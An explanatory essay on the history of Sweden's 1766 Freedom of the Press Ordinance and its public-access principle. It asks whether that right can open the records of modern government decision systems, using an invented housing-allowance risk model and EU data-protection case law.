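# Public access to official records and government AI: from Sweden's 1766 ordinance to trained models

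## The records behind a government decision system

The principle of public access (*offentlighetsprincipen*) is the rule in Swedish law that official documents are open to anyone unless a law makes them secret. An official document is, roughly, a text, image or recording that a public authority holds and has either received or drawn up. The principle goes back to the Ordinance on the Freedom of Writing and of the Press of 2 December 1766, which let people obtain and print the state's papers. That ordinance lasted only until King Gustav III's coup of 1772, but later laws revived the principle. Its current form is in chapter 2 of *The Freedom of the Press Act* (1949), one of Sweden's constitutional laws.

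Public authorities in Sweden and elsewhere now leave many decisions about individuals partly or wholly to software. In *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection of essays on AI in public administration, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue that this threatens the principle of public access to official records even where no law has changed. They write that once an authority turns its regulations into code, it may be unable to explain a decision because an algorithm made it.

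The first question is what the right to read official records achieved for the Swedish press after 1766. The second is whether the same right can open the decision systems that governments now use, meaning software that makes an official decision about a person or helps an official to make it. The first question is complicated because the 1766 ordinance also widened the freedom to print. Jonas Nordin (2018), of the National Library of Sweden, explains that writers could discuss in print any topic that the law did not expressly exclude, without fear of reprisal. A lively press after 1766 might therefore owe more to that freedom than to open archives, so the most important evidence is what printers did with official papers. Answering the second question first requires some idea of what records a decision system has.

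### An invented housing allowance

Suppose a national agency pays a monthly housing allowance. Parliament has decided that a household with a monthly income below 25,000 kronor receives 40 per cent of the part of its rent above 4,000 kronor. One part of the agency's software calculates the amount using rules written by people, and is therefore called a rule-based system. An applicant with an income of 21,000 kronor and a rent of 9,000 should get 0.4 × (9,000 − 4,000) = 2,000 kronor a month.

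The other part is a trained model: a computer fitted its behaviour to past data, here several years of old applications. It estimates how likely an application is to contain an error. The agency uses it as a risk model, so the applications with the highest scores go to an investigator and the rest get their money at once. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model look at only two facts, the number of times the applicant has moved in the past two years ($m$) and the gap, in thousands of kronor, between the income she declared and the income in the tax register ($g$). It computes

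$$z = -3 + 0.8m + 0.5g, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where the second formula squeezes any $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. The applicant has moved twice and her gap is 2,000 kronor, so $z$ is −0.4 and her score is 0.40. The agency's cutoff is 0.35. Her file goes to an investigator, and her 2,000 kronor wait.

An agency that runs such a system has, or ought to have, the following on file:

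- The law and the internal instructions: the act of parliament that sets the allowance, plus the agency's own manual on how to apply it, for instance on whether a student grant counts as income.
- The source code, which is the text that programmers wrote to make the computer apply the allowance rule and run the model.
- The list of inputs, meaning every fact about an applicant that the system reads. Its gaps are informative too, since a reader can see whether citizenship or sex is on it.
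- The thresholds, the cutoffs that turn a number into an action. Parliament voted on the 25,000 kronor. Nobody outside the agency voted on the 0.35, and the agency may have chosen it to suit the number of files its investigators can handle.
- The training data: the old applications, each with a note of whether an investigator found an error.
- The weights, the numbers that training set and that determine the model's output for a given input. Here they are −3, 0.8 and 0.5; large models have billions.
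- Evaluation reports, in which the agency or someone it hired measured how often the model flags people who made no error, and perhaps whether it does so more often for some groups than for others.
- The contract with the supplier, which settles what the supplier delivers, who owns the code and what the agency has promised to keep confidential.
- The log of a single decision: the date, the facts the system read about this applicant, her score of 0.40, the version of the model, and the result.

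Gutiérrez David (2023), in *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes*, studied disputes over decision systems in French, Italian and British education. Besides source code, she points to functional and technical specifications (descriptions of what a program should do and how it does it) and third-party audits as records that let the public find a system's faults.

### How the records get out

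Anyone can ask for these records. Under *The Freedom of the Press Act*, a requester applies to the authority that holds the document. Article 18 bars the authority from asking who the requester is or why they want the document, except as far as it needs to know to judge whether it can release it. The requester may read the document on the spot, free of charge, "immediately, or as soon as possible", or pay a fixed fee for a copy. If part of a document is secret, the authority must still release the rest. A requester who is refused can normally appeal to a court.

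This is a strong right, but it depends on the requester knowing or guessing that a record exists. It also covers only existing documents. A journalist who obtains the housing model's weights can see that each move adds 0.8 to $z$, but chapter 2 does not oblige the agency to write her a memo explaining why.

When authorities publish records without a request, readers don't have to guess what to ask for. An authority may publish its code online by choice or because a statute requires it, and some governments keep algorithm registers, which are public lists of the decision systems their authorities use. Gutiérrez David regards access on request and publication as the two ways freedom of information law can make decision systems accountable, and she stresses the importance of publication required by law. But someone other than the reader chooses what to publish. A register entry could describe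 the housing model accurately and leave out the 0.35.

The applicant herself also has a claim to an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on the last of these. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

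*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, clarified how much information that means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court listed what she would need: her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also included the scores that the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

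That list is close to a request for the inputs, the weights and the logs. The Court of Justice instead held that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The housing applicant could be told in one sentence that if she had moved once instead of twice, her score would have been 0.23 and the agency would have paid her immediately.

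The judges also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must still give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person gets to see. An Austrian provision denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

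It is less certain that the housing applicant could rely on any of this, because a human investigator will look at her file. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had already read Article 22 broadly in 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. By analogy, a risk score that officials nearly always follow looks like an automated decision too. Vinge and Fjaestad would probably agree, since they think employees often find it difficult or impossible to reject what the machine proposes, which leaves little real difference between making a decision and supporting one. But the housing model only picks files for checking. The agency could argue that a delay is neither a refusal nor a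 "similarly significant" effect. That argument has some merit, though the delay may be significant for a household that cannot pay its rent in the meantime.

These articles may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would, among other things, weaken Article 22. A draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer included that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights organisation EDRi. In October 2026 White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had settled their position and that negotiations were waiting for the European Parliament. Parliament should have its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

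Even at its strongest, the right to an explanation has a different purpose from the right to official documents. As the Court reads it, the right to an explanation is mainly meant to let the affected person contest the decision. Chapter 2 of *The Freedom of the Press Act* gives everyone the right to official documents, to encourage the free exchange of opinion and the availability of comprehensive information. An applicant can learn from her explanation why the model flagged her, but not whether it flags people in her neighbourhood twice as often as people across town. A newspaper that wants to find out has no right to an explanation.

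### Three tests

Whether the Swedish principle transfers to decision systems can be settled only record by record, with three questions:

1. Is it a document that the authority holds?
2. Does a secrecy ground cover it, that is, an interest listed in law that allows the authority to withhold it?
3. Can an outsider learn from it how the system makes decisions?

The act of parliament and the agency's manual are plainly documents the agency holds. Gutiérrez David finds a growing consensus across countries that source code and algorithms are also public records, unless a statutory exemption applies. A model's weights are harder to classify because they may be stored on the supplier's server, where the agency can submit an application and receive a score without ever holding the weights. If the software overwrites its log every month, the earlier entries are lost.

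Article 2 of chapter 2 of the Swedish constitution permits restrictions on access only to protect seven interests: national security and foreign relations; central fiscal, monetary and currency policy; the inspection and supervisory work of authorities; the prevention and prosecution of crime; the economic interests of public institutions; the personal or economic circumstances of individuals; and the preservation of animal and plant species. A statute must also spell out each restriction precisely, so an official cannot refuse a request simply because release seems unwise. Several of these interests are relevant to the housing system. The agency will cite inspection or crime prevention, arguing that people who know the cutoff and the inputs can arrange their applications to stay under 0.35. The training data and the logs contain many details of people's private circumstances, and the supplier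 will want protection for its business.

A requester who passes both tests gets a file, but it may not tell her anything. Some critics therefore consider freedom of information law the wrong instrument, because a decision system is a "black box" that releasing papers will not open. Gutiérrez David disagrees, partly because courts apply that phrase to decision systems whether or not they involve AI. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State applied it to software behind permits for livestock farms' nitrogen emissions, because the people affected could not see the choices, data and assumptions in it. In 2020 a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system that produced risk reports on individuals to combat social security, tax and labour fraud, and stressed that it could not verify how the system arrived at even a simple decision tree. Simple decision trees are among the easiest models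 to read, so the judges seem to have lacked information, which an access request can in principle supply. Such a request helps much less with a model that its own designers cannot fully understand.

Vinge and Fjaestad insist that taking part in democracy should never require technical expertise, and they do not want calls for "AI literacy" to replace the state's duty to explain itself. That seems right as a demand on governments, but it is too strict as a test of a released record, since most people cannot read source code. A more sensible standard is that some outsider, such as a reporter with a statistician's help, can work out from the record what the system does and tell everyone else.

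By that standard the rule-based half of the housing system does well. With the act and the code, a reader can check the 2,000 kronor by hand, and the same facts will always give the same answer. Vinge and Fjaestad think such predictability is scarcely possible with generative AI. A reader can't interpret the model's three weights without the list of inputs. With the list, a reader can see that moving house counts against an applicant, but not whether it should. To judge that, a reader would want the training data, which contains more private information about other people than any other record, so the agency has its strongest case for refusing to release it. An evaluation report with error rates for different groups contains far less private information, and for many requesters it may be the better record to ask for, if the agency ever commissioned one.

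## How Sweden opened its official records, 1727–1766

The right to read official documents came from a parliament that had taken most of the king's power. Charles XII, an absolute monarch, died in 1718 during a long war, and the constitution that followed handed the government to a Council of the Realm with sixteen members. The king chaired it with two votes and a casting vote, so the others could easily outvote him. The Council answered to the Diet, the Swedish parliament, where nobles, clergy, burghers and peasants met and voted as four separate estates. Nordin estimates in *The Swedish Freedom of Print Act of 1776* (the title misprints the year) that about sixty per cent of adult men could take part in Diet elections, at least indirectly, far more than anywhere else in Europe.

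Two loose parties formed in Sweden in the 1730s. The Hats sought French support and favoured an active financial policy. The Caps wanted peace with Russia and careful public spending. The Hats held power from 1739 to 1765.

Printers, meanwhile, needed a censor's approval for every manuscript. King Charles XI had created the office of censor in 1684, and it outlived absolute monarchy. The censor worked under the Chancery Board, a government department whose president was in effect prime minister. A committee of the Diet traced how the two had operated in its *Report on the freedom of writing and printing* of December 1765, which the Chydenius Selected Works reprint in English. The committee quoted the board's instruction of 1688, under which the censor could reject whatever was "harmful" or "vexatious", and an ordinance of 1720 with the words "objectionable or indecent". Nobody had defined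 any of these terms. The board once banned the travel diary of the royal architect, Carl Hårleman, only because he had noted that the battle fleet at Karlskrona was moored among timber buildings and wooden warehouses. The board later changed its mind.

### Proposals that failed

Anders Bachmanson, a burgher who had spent eighteen months in London, moved in the Diet of 1727 to abolish this system. According to Nordin's *An indispensable means in a free state* (2025), the burghers liked a longer version of the motion and wanted to print it, which required the censor's permission. The censor did not feel able to rule on a text that called for abolishing his own job, so he passed it to the Chancery Board. The board answered that the motion was unnecessary because Swedes could already publish anything that was not seditious, blasphemous, defamatory or immoral. A few months later Bachmanson left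 for Lisbon as consul.

Court records opened first. In 1735 the king allowed people to print them together with the verdict, and litigants who felt wronged by a court used this to put their case to readers. The permission did not cover the judges' individual votes.

In 1739 a young count, Henning Gyllenborg, proposed a free press to the estate of the nobles. Within a week his uncle Carl became Chancery President and their party took over the government. Nordin thinks this is why the motion failed, since a free press is more useful to a party in opposition than to one in power.

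Anders Johan von Höpken, the next Hat leader to praise press freedom, behaved in much the same way. In 1755, as Chancery President, he defended a journal friendly to his party by telling the Council that the people had to know the constitution to use their freedom. Four years later he presided over the questioning of a man who had acted on that idea.

Peter Forsskål, a young philosopher who taught economics at Uppsala, published the eight-page pamphlet *Thoughts on Civil Liberty* in 1759. Its central claim was that civil liberty depends on "limited Government and unlimited freedom of the written word". Nordin, in *Ny lag bäddar för medborgarmakt*, reads this as the whole foundation of a civil society in one sentence, namely a government with limited powers, checked by an enlightened public. Juha Manninen, a historian of ideas who wrote the main essay in Mustonen's collection *The World's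 First Freedom of Information Act* (2006), adds that Forsskål wanted citizens to be able to get information about the state of society and use it for the common good. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *'Freedom of Information' at 250* suggests that he gave perhaps the best statement of the reasoning behind the 1766 ordinance. He did not draft rules about which officials had to hand over which papers.

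The censor, Niclas von Oelreich, had approved the pamphlet after making two changes. He added attacks on the government to its list of things writers should not publish, and he cut a passage arguing that free writing could not endanger religion, the constitution or anyone's honour, because truth wins when people may question and defend it on equal terms. The Chancery still summoned Forsskål, Oelreich and the printer. Forsskål kept asking which law he had broken and got no answer. His questioners conceded that other authors had published the same opinions, but in large works for educated citizens, whereas he had put them in a cheap pamphlet in Swedish.

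Forsskål had already handed out his 500 copies, and a search recovered 79. In February 1760 the government banned the pamphlet and set a fine of 1,000 silver daler for anyone who owned, sold or distributed it. A ship's captain earned that much in eighteen months. The board then forbade all discussion of the constitution, which also prevented it from publishing its own party's views. Forsskål joined a Danish expedition to Arabia. In October 1761 he wrote from Alexandria to his old teacher Carl Linnaeus, asking for news of the Diet and the freedom of writing. He died in 1763.

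In 1761 the Diet set up a subcommittee of ten men from all four estates and both parties. It kept no minutes, but its drafts show a modest plan. Writers could debate politics and economics, and people could print many documents from courts and government agencies, though not the minutes of the Diet or the Council. The censor would stay and approve official documents before their release. Marie-Christine Skuncke, a literary historian whose work Nordin cites, points out that Oelreich was not a strict censor by this time. In her view access to records mattered more than censorship, because critics saw access as a way to fight arbitrary conduct by agencies under Hat control. The Diet closed in June 1762 without a decision.

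### The committee of 1765–66 and Anders Chydenius

The Caps won the election of 1765. That June a schoolmaster named Anders Kraftman presented the Diet with the *Memorial on the Freedom of Printing*, which Anders Chydenius had written. Chydenius was a chaplain from Ostrobothnia, on the Finnish side of the kingdom, who had entered politics to oppose a rule that barred his region's towns from shipping their own tar abroad and made them sell it through merchants in Stockholm. In the memorial, also reprinted in the Chydenius Selected Works, he argued that without a free press the Estates could not know enough to make good laws, and that "administrators of the law will be subject to no control".

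The Diet gave the question to the Third Committee, a branch of the Grand Deputation. The committee had six nobles and three members from each of the other estates, with Oelreich as an adviser without a vote, and it met 21 times between August 1765 and July 1766. According to Nordin's *Commentary on The Swedish Freedom of the Press Ordinance (1766)* (2023), the members looked for a foreign law to copy and found none. Britain came closest, but its writers had no legal protection and its courts applied the rules on printing arbitrarily.

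The committee first discussed opening official records on 9 December 1765, argued about it at several more meetings, and accepted it on 24 February 1766. The harder dispute came on 7 April in the Grand Deputation, over the minutes of the Diet itself. The economic historian Lars Magnusson describes it in the Chydenius Selected Works' *Commentary on the Report and on the Additional report on the freedom of printing*. Nobles warned that delegates would no longer speak their minds if anyone could print what they said. But the relevant section of the Diet Act, when read aloud, turned out not to forbid printing the minutes. The meeting compromised by allowing people to print only minutes and documents written after the new law took effect, a defeat for Chydenius, who wanted to expose old misdeeds.

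Two weeks later, with several conservative members absent, the committee took up censorship. Its *Additional report on the freedom of printing* argued against it on practical grounds. The censor and the Chancery Board were "both prosecutors and judges" of every author, and each had banned works that the other had passed. The report added that a free state has parties, and a censor will lean towards one of them. The committee also worried that the more freely the censor could read officials' confidential work, the more they would want him on their side, and that their backing would leave him with little to fear from the authors he silenced. The members blamed the country's poor condition mainly on "obscurantism and secrecy".

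Oelreich spoke in defence of his office and lost. Chydenius had proposed making printers answerable for what they printed, and Oelreich objected, probably rightly, that frightened printers would turn away controversial texts. The committee made authors responsible instead.

Historians disagree about how much credit Chydenius deserves for the ordinance. Manninen calls him central to drafting the law. *China and the World's First Freedom of Information Act* (2013) also credits its passage largely to him, and links the law to an admiring picture of China as prosperous and stable. Magnusson has no doubt that Chydenius was the main author of the December report, but considers it a collective product. Nordin calls him only one of the driving forces in the committee, and writes in *From seemly subjects to enlightened citizens* (2018) that the ordinance would never have appeared without the peculiar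 politics of the period.

The textual evidence favours Chydenius more than Nordin's phrase suggests, at least for one important paragraph. The December report contains the argument that an upright judge with a clear conscience need not fear people, and that secret voting therefore protects only bad judges. §7 of the ordinance repeats it almost word for word. But Chydenius lost his seat in July 1766, mainly for a pamphlet against his own party's monetary policy, and others changed the draft before the vote. One change made it more radical. Between April and December, someone dropped the cutoff agreed in the April compromise, so the ordinance covers "old or recent voting records" and whatever the authorities had issued or would issue. Chydenius had wanted this but failed to win it while he still had his seat.

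### What the ordinance opened

The ordinance's first three paragraphs list what nobody could print. §1 forbids anything that conflicts with "our true faith", in the words of Giles and Graves's translation, *His Majesty's Gracious Ordinance Regarding the Freedom of Writing and of the Press* (2016). The fine was 300 silver daler, or between five and six months of that ship's captain's pay. Manuscripts on doctrine still needed the approval of the nearest consistory, the church's regional board. §2 forbids attacks on the constitution. §3 forbids insults to the royal house, councillors, officials, private citizens and foreign rulers, as well as writing that promotes vice. Insulting the Estates could be punished by death.

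§4 frees the printer from liability if he names the author when a case comes to court. It also lets any subject prosecute an offence, but a plaintiff who sues without good cause faces the penalty the accused would have suffered. The next seven paragraphs cover what people could print, and most concern the state's own papers.

| Paragraph | What people could print | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
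| §5 | Any subject that §§1–3 do not clearly forbid; treaties with foreign powers | Any part of a treaty "that ought to remain secret" |
| §6 | Case files of courts and public authorities | Criminal cases that private parties had settled, unless they agreed or had died; details of grave crimes, blasphemy and superstition |
| §7 | How each judge or official voted, with full names | Votes in cases still awaiting judgment |
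| §8 | The votes of the Council's members | "secret ministerial business" |
| §9 | A party's own account of a case, with the documents | Nothing, but the account had to be true |
| §10 | Decisions, instructions, official letters, petitions, and records of what officials had done, "both legitimate and illegitimate" | No exception of its own |
| §11 | Minutes, votes and reports of the Diet and its committees | Foreign negotiations that required secrecy; committee papers before the full estate had received them; parts of royal bills |

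§10 also provided that "free access to all archives shall be permitted", so that people could copy documents on the spot or obtain certified copies. Under §6, officials had to provide case files "immediately" to any applicant. Under §7, they had to release voting records for a fee as soon as the court had given judgment, to anyone who asked, "whether involved in the case or not". An official who refused or obstructed a request lost his post, a penalty set out in both §6 and §10. The current law provides for an appeal to a court and is less severe on officials.

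Today an authority should not normally ask for a requester's reasons. This reverses a condition in §7, which refers to a person who "states he wishes to print" the records. Nordin holds that requesters did not have to give a purpose, and §10 does not require one, but the drafters plainly had in mind someone who intended to print the records.

The exceptions are loosely worded. According to Nordin's 2023 commentary, the committee intended to keep foreign negotiations and documents relating to state security secret, but the ordinance never mentions state security. Its closest wording is "secret ministerial business" in §8 and, in the passage on royal bills in §11, "anything that should remain undisclosed". The committee had complained about undefined phrases like these in the censor's instructions. The protection for unfinished business is much clearer because it ends at a fixed moment, either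 the judgment in a court case or the delivery of a committee's paper to the full estate.

Nordin also noted that, for the Council, §8 mentions only the members' votes, so it is unclear whether readers could demand the minutes of what the councillors had said as well as the votes.

### The nobles' vote and §14

The estates voted in October 1766. The burghers and peasants approved the law without reservation, and the clergy approved it on condition that theological censorship stayed. The nobles voted against it, arguing mainly that public access to official records conflicted with the Instrument of Government, the constitution that had ended absolute rule.

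Part of this objection goes back to a dispute of the 1740s over whether delegates had to account to their voters. The Diet of 1746–47 condemned the idea that voters could instruct or recall a delegate. Printed minutes would have let voters see whether their delegate had done as he promised, though without restoring their power to recall him. Chydenius knew this, and in a draft that Manninen quotes, he wrote that a nation is free when its "light" binds the hands of the estates. He toned this down in the version for the committee, but §11 still says that people should be able to satisfy themselves of the "honourable conduct of their delegates".

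Magnusson, in the Chydenius Selected Works' *Commentary on The Memorial on the Freedom of Printing*, thinks the printing of documents and minutes was probably more controversial than the end of censorship. He notes that opinion divided by estate rather than party, with noble Caps and noble Hats both opposing the reform. Self-interest may have played a role. Until that autumn the official table of ranks reserved the eleven highest classes of public office for nobles, so many of the files the law would open were about their own work.

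The ordinance had the support of three of the four estates, which was enough for an ordinary law, but a constitutional law needed all four. The committee had always meant the ordinance to be constitutional, and at its first meeting Chydenius had insisted on making it hard for a later government to repeal. The access rules therefore kept the ordinance from getting the protection its drafters most wanted.

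In place of constitutional status, §14 gave the king's subjects the same confidence in their freedom of writing as "an unalterable Constitution" would. Nobody could "advocate even the slightest distortion or limitation" of the ordinance, on pain of royal disfavour, and the king bound himself not to alter it either. Nordin called the ordinance a constitutional law in a 2016 lecture, but his later accounts describe it as a law that had the force of a constitution without being one. After Gustav III's coup, a new constitution repealed all constitutional statutes adopted since 1680, and some eighteen months later the Svea Court of Appeal had to ask the king whether the ordinance was among them. He replied that it was, so the constitutional force §14 had given the ordinance led to its repeal.

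A royal wedding delayed the king's signature on the ordinance until 2 December 1766. Laws took effect only after priests had read them aloud in church, and a backlog at the royal printers held this one up until mid-February 1767.

### What the access was for

In his 2025 article, Nordin argues that the ordinance's real purpose was to give insight into the central administration, and that freedom of the press was a means to it. Lars-Folke Landgrén, a press historian whom he cites, stresses the ordinance's usefulness against rule by officials. Nordin is impressed that the Caps, while in power, gave their opponents, the Hats, a tool for influencing opinion. Landgrén's emphasis makes the reform look less selfless, because the Hats had run the agencies for a quarter of a century and the opened files would largely be theirs.

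The committee's papers give Nordin less support than one would expect. In the April report, the members call censorship "the principal issue" before them. In the December report, they argue at length for free printing but hardly mention access, apart from access to the judges' votes. Nordin's 2023 commentary presents open records as the committee's first decision, but by the dates in his 2025 article, the members reached their final agreement on open records in late February, three months after deciding that the law would punish only what it expressly prohibited.

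His best evidence is the ordinance itself. By his count, seven of its fifteen paragraphs set out the extent of public access, although §5 is mostly about permitted topics. §11 is written for voters, since it says that future reports of the Diet's proceedings should be printed early enough before the next Diet for everyone to inform himself and send in proposals. Landgrén's reading better fits §§7 and 10, which deal with named votes and the illegitimate acts of officials and threaten dismissal. It also fits the memorial of 1765 and Skuncke's account of the 1761 subcommittee. The drafters probably had both uses in mind, and the requests people made from 1767 are a better guide to which mattered more.

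## What the ordinance did for the press and political debate, 1767–1774

The first person to use the new right was an official, Daniel Tilas, the governor of Dalarna. On 27 February 1767, about two weeks after the ordinance took effect, the Council of the Realm discussed his request to see its decisions on three appointments to public office. Nordin has gone through the Council's minutes from January 1767 to December 1772, and his 2025 article describes how little the councillors had settled in advance. They had to work out what form a request should take, who should receive it and what it would cost.

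Gustaf Adolf Hiärne argued that the Estates could not have meant to make access difficult, so the Council should release papers even on "a merely verbal request". Fredrik von Friesendorff objected to the word "application" because an authority can refuse an application, and in his view the ordinance left the Council no power to refuse. Most of their colleagues thought this was hair-splitting. They decided that requesters must write on stamped paper, which carried a fee, as people did in most other dealings with the state. Tilas got his copies. Three days later the Council issued a proclamation reminding everyone that the laws against insulting the king and spreading groundless rumours still applied.

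Some councillors also wanted to release as little as they could. According to Nordin (2025), in *1766 års tryckfrihetsförordning*, they read the law narrowly and tried to obstruct requests, and Esbjörn Christian Reuterholm repeatedly spoke against them that spring. In one speech he called it an excellent advantage that the inhabitants could now check the conduct of officials high and low, who could no longer hide it in closed minutes. The drafters had wanted access both to inform voters and to restrain officials, and Reuterholm was thinking of the second aim.

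By 30 July 1772 the Council had received 86 requests, a little more than one a month. It granted 72 in full and 6 in part, and refused 8. Only five of the refusals stood, all from March and April 1767, before the Council had a routine. The Council withdrew a sixth, made in March 1768, a month later. The last two concerned the same matter. The Diet overruled the Council on it, and the minutes appeared in print. Nordin concludes that access came to work as the legislators had intended, although many requests still set off long debates about principle.

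The Council listed every document it released and soon used the lists to check whether the documents had appeared in print. A printer who let a reasonable time pass without publishing had to come and answer the Council's questions. Unlike Swedish authorities today, the councillors expected requesters to publish. This probably kept the number of requests down, because a curious person without a printer had little reason to ask. The number of requests, 86, is therefore a poor measure of how many people learned something from them.

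### Requests to other authorities

Nordin's figures cover only the Council. For the courts and agencies there are only scattered cases, some of which Hirschfeldt (2008), in *1766 års tryckfrihetsförordning och offentlighetsprincipens utveckling*, takes from a thesis on censorship by the historian Anders Burius. Hirschfeldt, a senior judge, thinks it is hard to tell how people applied the principle of public access in these years. But from the start, the Chancellor of Justice, who was then both chief prosecutor and supervisor of officials, received troublesome complaints from private people and authorities about other authorities that would not hand over their papers.

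At the end of 1767, a judge in the town of Alingsås refused to release a set of minutes. He told the Chancellor that he knew of the ordinance, but that nobody had sent his court a copy. The applicant then obtained a certificate stating that the local priest had read the ordinance aloud from the pulpit. The Göta Court of Appeal found that the judge had broken the ordinance and ought to lose his post, but acquitted him because he had not received the text. The Chancellor was uneasy about accepting ignorance of the law as an excuse, but he let the matter drop.

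A lieutenant named Törning, who had served in the Swedish East India Company, asked for documents about a disastrous expedition to Canton. The Chancellor demanded their release, but the company refused, saying its royal privileges protected it. The Board of Trade was split. One member favoured release and another argued that the papers contained secret trade statistics, but the Board eventually ordered the company to hand them over. The company appealed to the king, and the Board stood by its decision. The surviving record ends there. A right to read documents was no help when the documents had been destroyed, and Hirschfeldt adds that the company had usually destroyed its account books after they were audited so that nobody could bring further charges.

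Tilas, Törning and the applicant in Alingsås all seem to have wanted to know how somebody in authority had behaved. This favours Landgrén's view that access was useful mainly against rule by officials. But three cases are a very small sample, and two of them are on record only because someone refused access.

### How much more people printed

Swedish printers produced far more after the 1766 ordinance. In his 2025 article, Nordin puts the average at about 450 titles a year in the six years before it and over 850 a year in 1767–72. The figures come from the national bibliography, which Nordin (2020), in *En revolution i tryck*, warns leaves out periodicals and much small everyday printing and covers dissertations unevenly. He trusts it for relative changes because the gaps are much the same from year to year. The two accounts differ on what followed the coup of 1772. In the 2025 article, output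 drops at once to its earlier level, while in the 2020 study it falls but stays above the pre-1766 level and continues to rise slowly.

Stockholm had 11 newspapers and journals in 1760 and 28 in 1770, while the total for the whole country rose from 15 to 35. Publishers started about twelve new papers a year between 1767 and 1774, compared with one or two a year before, but more than half of the century's new papers closed within a year. One that lasted was *Dagligt Allehanda*, which became Sweden's first daily in 1767. The number of printers in Stockholm rose from seven in 1766 to ten in 1771, and the number of bookshops from two in 1760 to six in 1770. There was no comparable change in the provinces.

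Political pamphlets increased most. Nordin's 2025 article counts 749 from 1760–79 in the collections of the National Library of Sweden (the 2020 study has 746). Nearly 600 of these, or 80 per cent, date from 1767–72, an average of 99 a year.

He has described this increase in two very different ways. In 2025 he wrote that annual output "almost tripled". In his lecture of 2016, published two years later, Nordin spoke of "at least a twelvefold increase". The main reason for the difference is the baseline. The tripling compares 99.3 pamphlets a year with 37.3, the average for all twenty years. But the six busy years are part of that average and pull it up. Without them, the other fourteen years come to

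$$\frac{749 - 596}{14} \approx 11$$

pamphlets a year, so the busy years produced about nine times as many.

The twelvefold figure compares the freedom years with "the immediately preceding years" and is estimated from the number of archive capsules, the boxes in which the library keeps its pamphlets. *Ett år med fritt ord* (Nordin 2017) appears to give the numbers behind this estimate: six capsules for 1700–1765, twenty-three for 1766–1772 and two from then until 1809, with around fifty pamphlets in each capsule.

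| Years used as the baseline | Pamphlets a year in those years | Increase in the freedom years |
|---|---|---|
| All of 1760–79 | 37 | 2.7 times |
| 1760–79 without 1767–72 | 11 | 9 times |
| 1760–66, if nobody had published any after 1772 | 22 | 4.5 times |
| 1700–65, estimated from capsules | 4.5 | 36 times |

The capsules are a rough measure. Twenty-three capsules of fifty pamphlets each would hold 1,150, about twice the number in the later count. The capsules also cover all of 1766, when the ordinance was not yet in force.

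The third row of the table, a limiting case, casts doubt on the twelvefold figure. Half of the fourteen quiet years came after the coup, when by Nordin's account pamphleteering almost stopped. Most of the 153 pamphlets outside the busy period must therefore date from 1760–66, which could mean as many as 22 a year. A twelvefold increase would require only about eight a year in those seven years, and more pamphlets would then have come out after the coup than before the ordinance. The twelvefold figure can be right only if "the immediately preceding years" means the quiet early 1760s and leaves out 1765 and 1766. Ninefold is the safest short description, though some of that contrast comes from how few pamphlets appeared after 1772.

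### How much of this was due to access

The archives opened just as most censorship ended, during a bitter party conflict, and any of the three could have caused a surge in pamphlets.

Some of the growth came too early for the ordinance to have caused it. The number of pamphlets had already risen noticeably in 1765. Two established Stockholm printers, Stolpe and Lange, seem to have expanded heavily in 1764–65, and three of the four new booksellers got their licences between August and November 1766, while the Diet was still finishing the law. In March 1766 a weekly paper in Norrköping was already praising press freedom as a pillar of the realm. Nordin suggests that censorship had been loosening for some years, more people could read, and politics had become more intense. He sees the ordinance as both a cause and an effect of the turmoil of 1765–72.

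The timing of the pamphlets also suggests that politics drove their output, which dipped slightly in 1767, when no Diet was sitting, and peaked with the Diets of 1769 and 1771. Handwritten pamphlets, which Swedes had circulated since the 1720s to avoid the censor, mostly followed the same pattern. People kept producing them even after they could print almost anything. More of them survive from the Diet of 1769–70, which lasted ten months, than from the Diet of 1760–62, which lasted nearly twenty-one months.

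Denmark is close to a test of what happens when a country ends censorship without opening its official records. Johann Friedrich Struensee, the royal physician who governed in place of a mentally ill king, did this in September 1770. Danish historians have counted 571 pamphlets between then and May 1773, or more than 18 a month, against about 8 a month in Sweden. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the Danish one rests on the collection of a contemporary official, Bolle Willum Luxdorph, who kept whatever he thought could not have appeared without the new freedom. Still, the Danes plainly did not need a right to official documents to publish pamphlets in large numbers.

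England let its censorship law lapse in 1695, and by 1775 it had perhaps 700 printing offices, whereas Sweden had 28 printers. The thirteen American colonies had about four times as many printers as Sweden, with a smaller population. But British readers had much less lawful access to their own legislature's proceedings than Swedish readers did. Parliament banned printed reports of its debates, and newspapers got round the ban by reporting in great detail on the parliaments of invented countries. Nordin's 2018 chapter describes how papers that went too far could be prosecuted even for these reports. Parliament began to tolerate reports of its debates only in 1771.

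Swedes published 17 court documents a year in 1735–66 and 124 a year in 1767–72. The rise is weaker evidence for the effect of access than it first appears, because they had been free to print these documents since the 1730s. The ordinance eased the conditions, partly by removing the censor and making judges' votes public. Earlier rules had required anyone who published a case to print the documents in full, but under the ordinance, as Hirschfeldt points out, nobody had to ask for or print more than he wanted. That must have made it a good deal cheaper to appeal to the public over a lost lawsuit.

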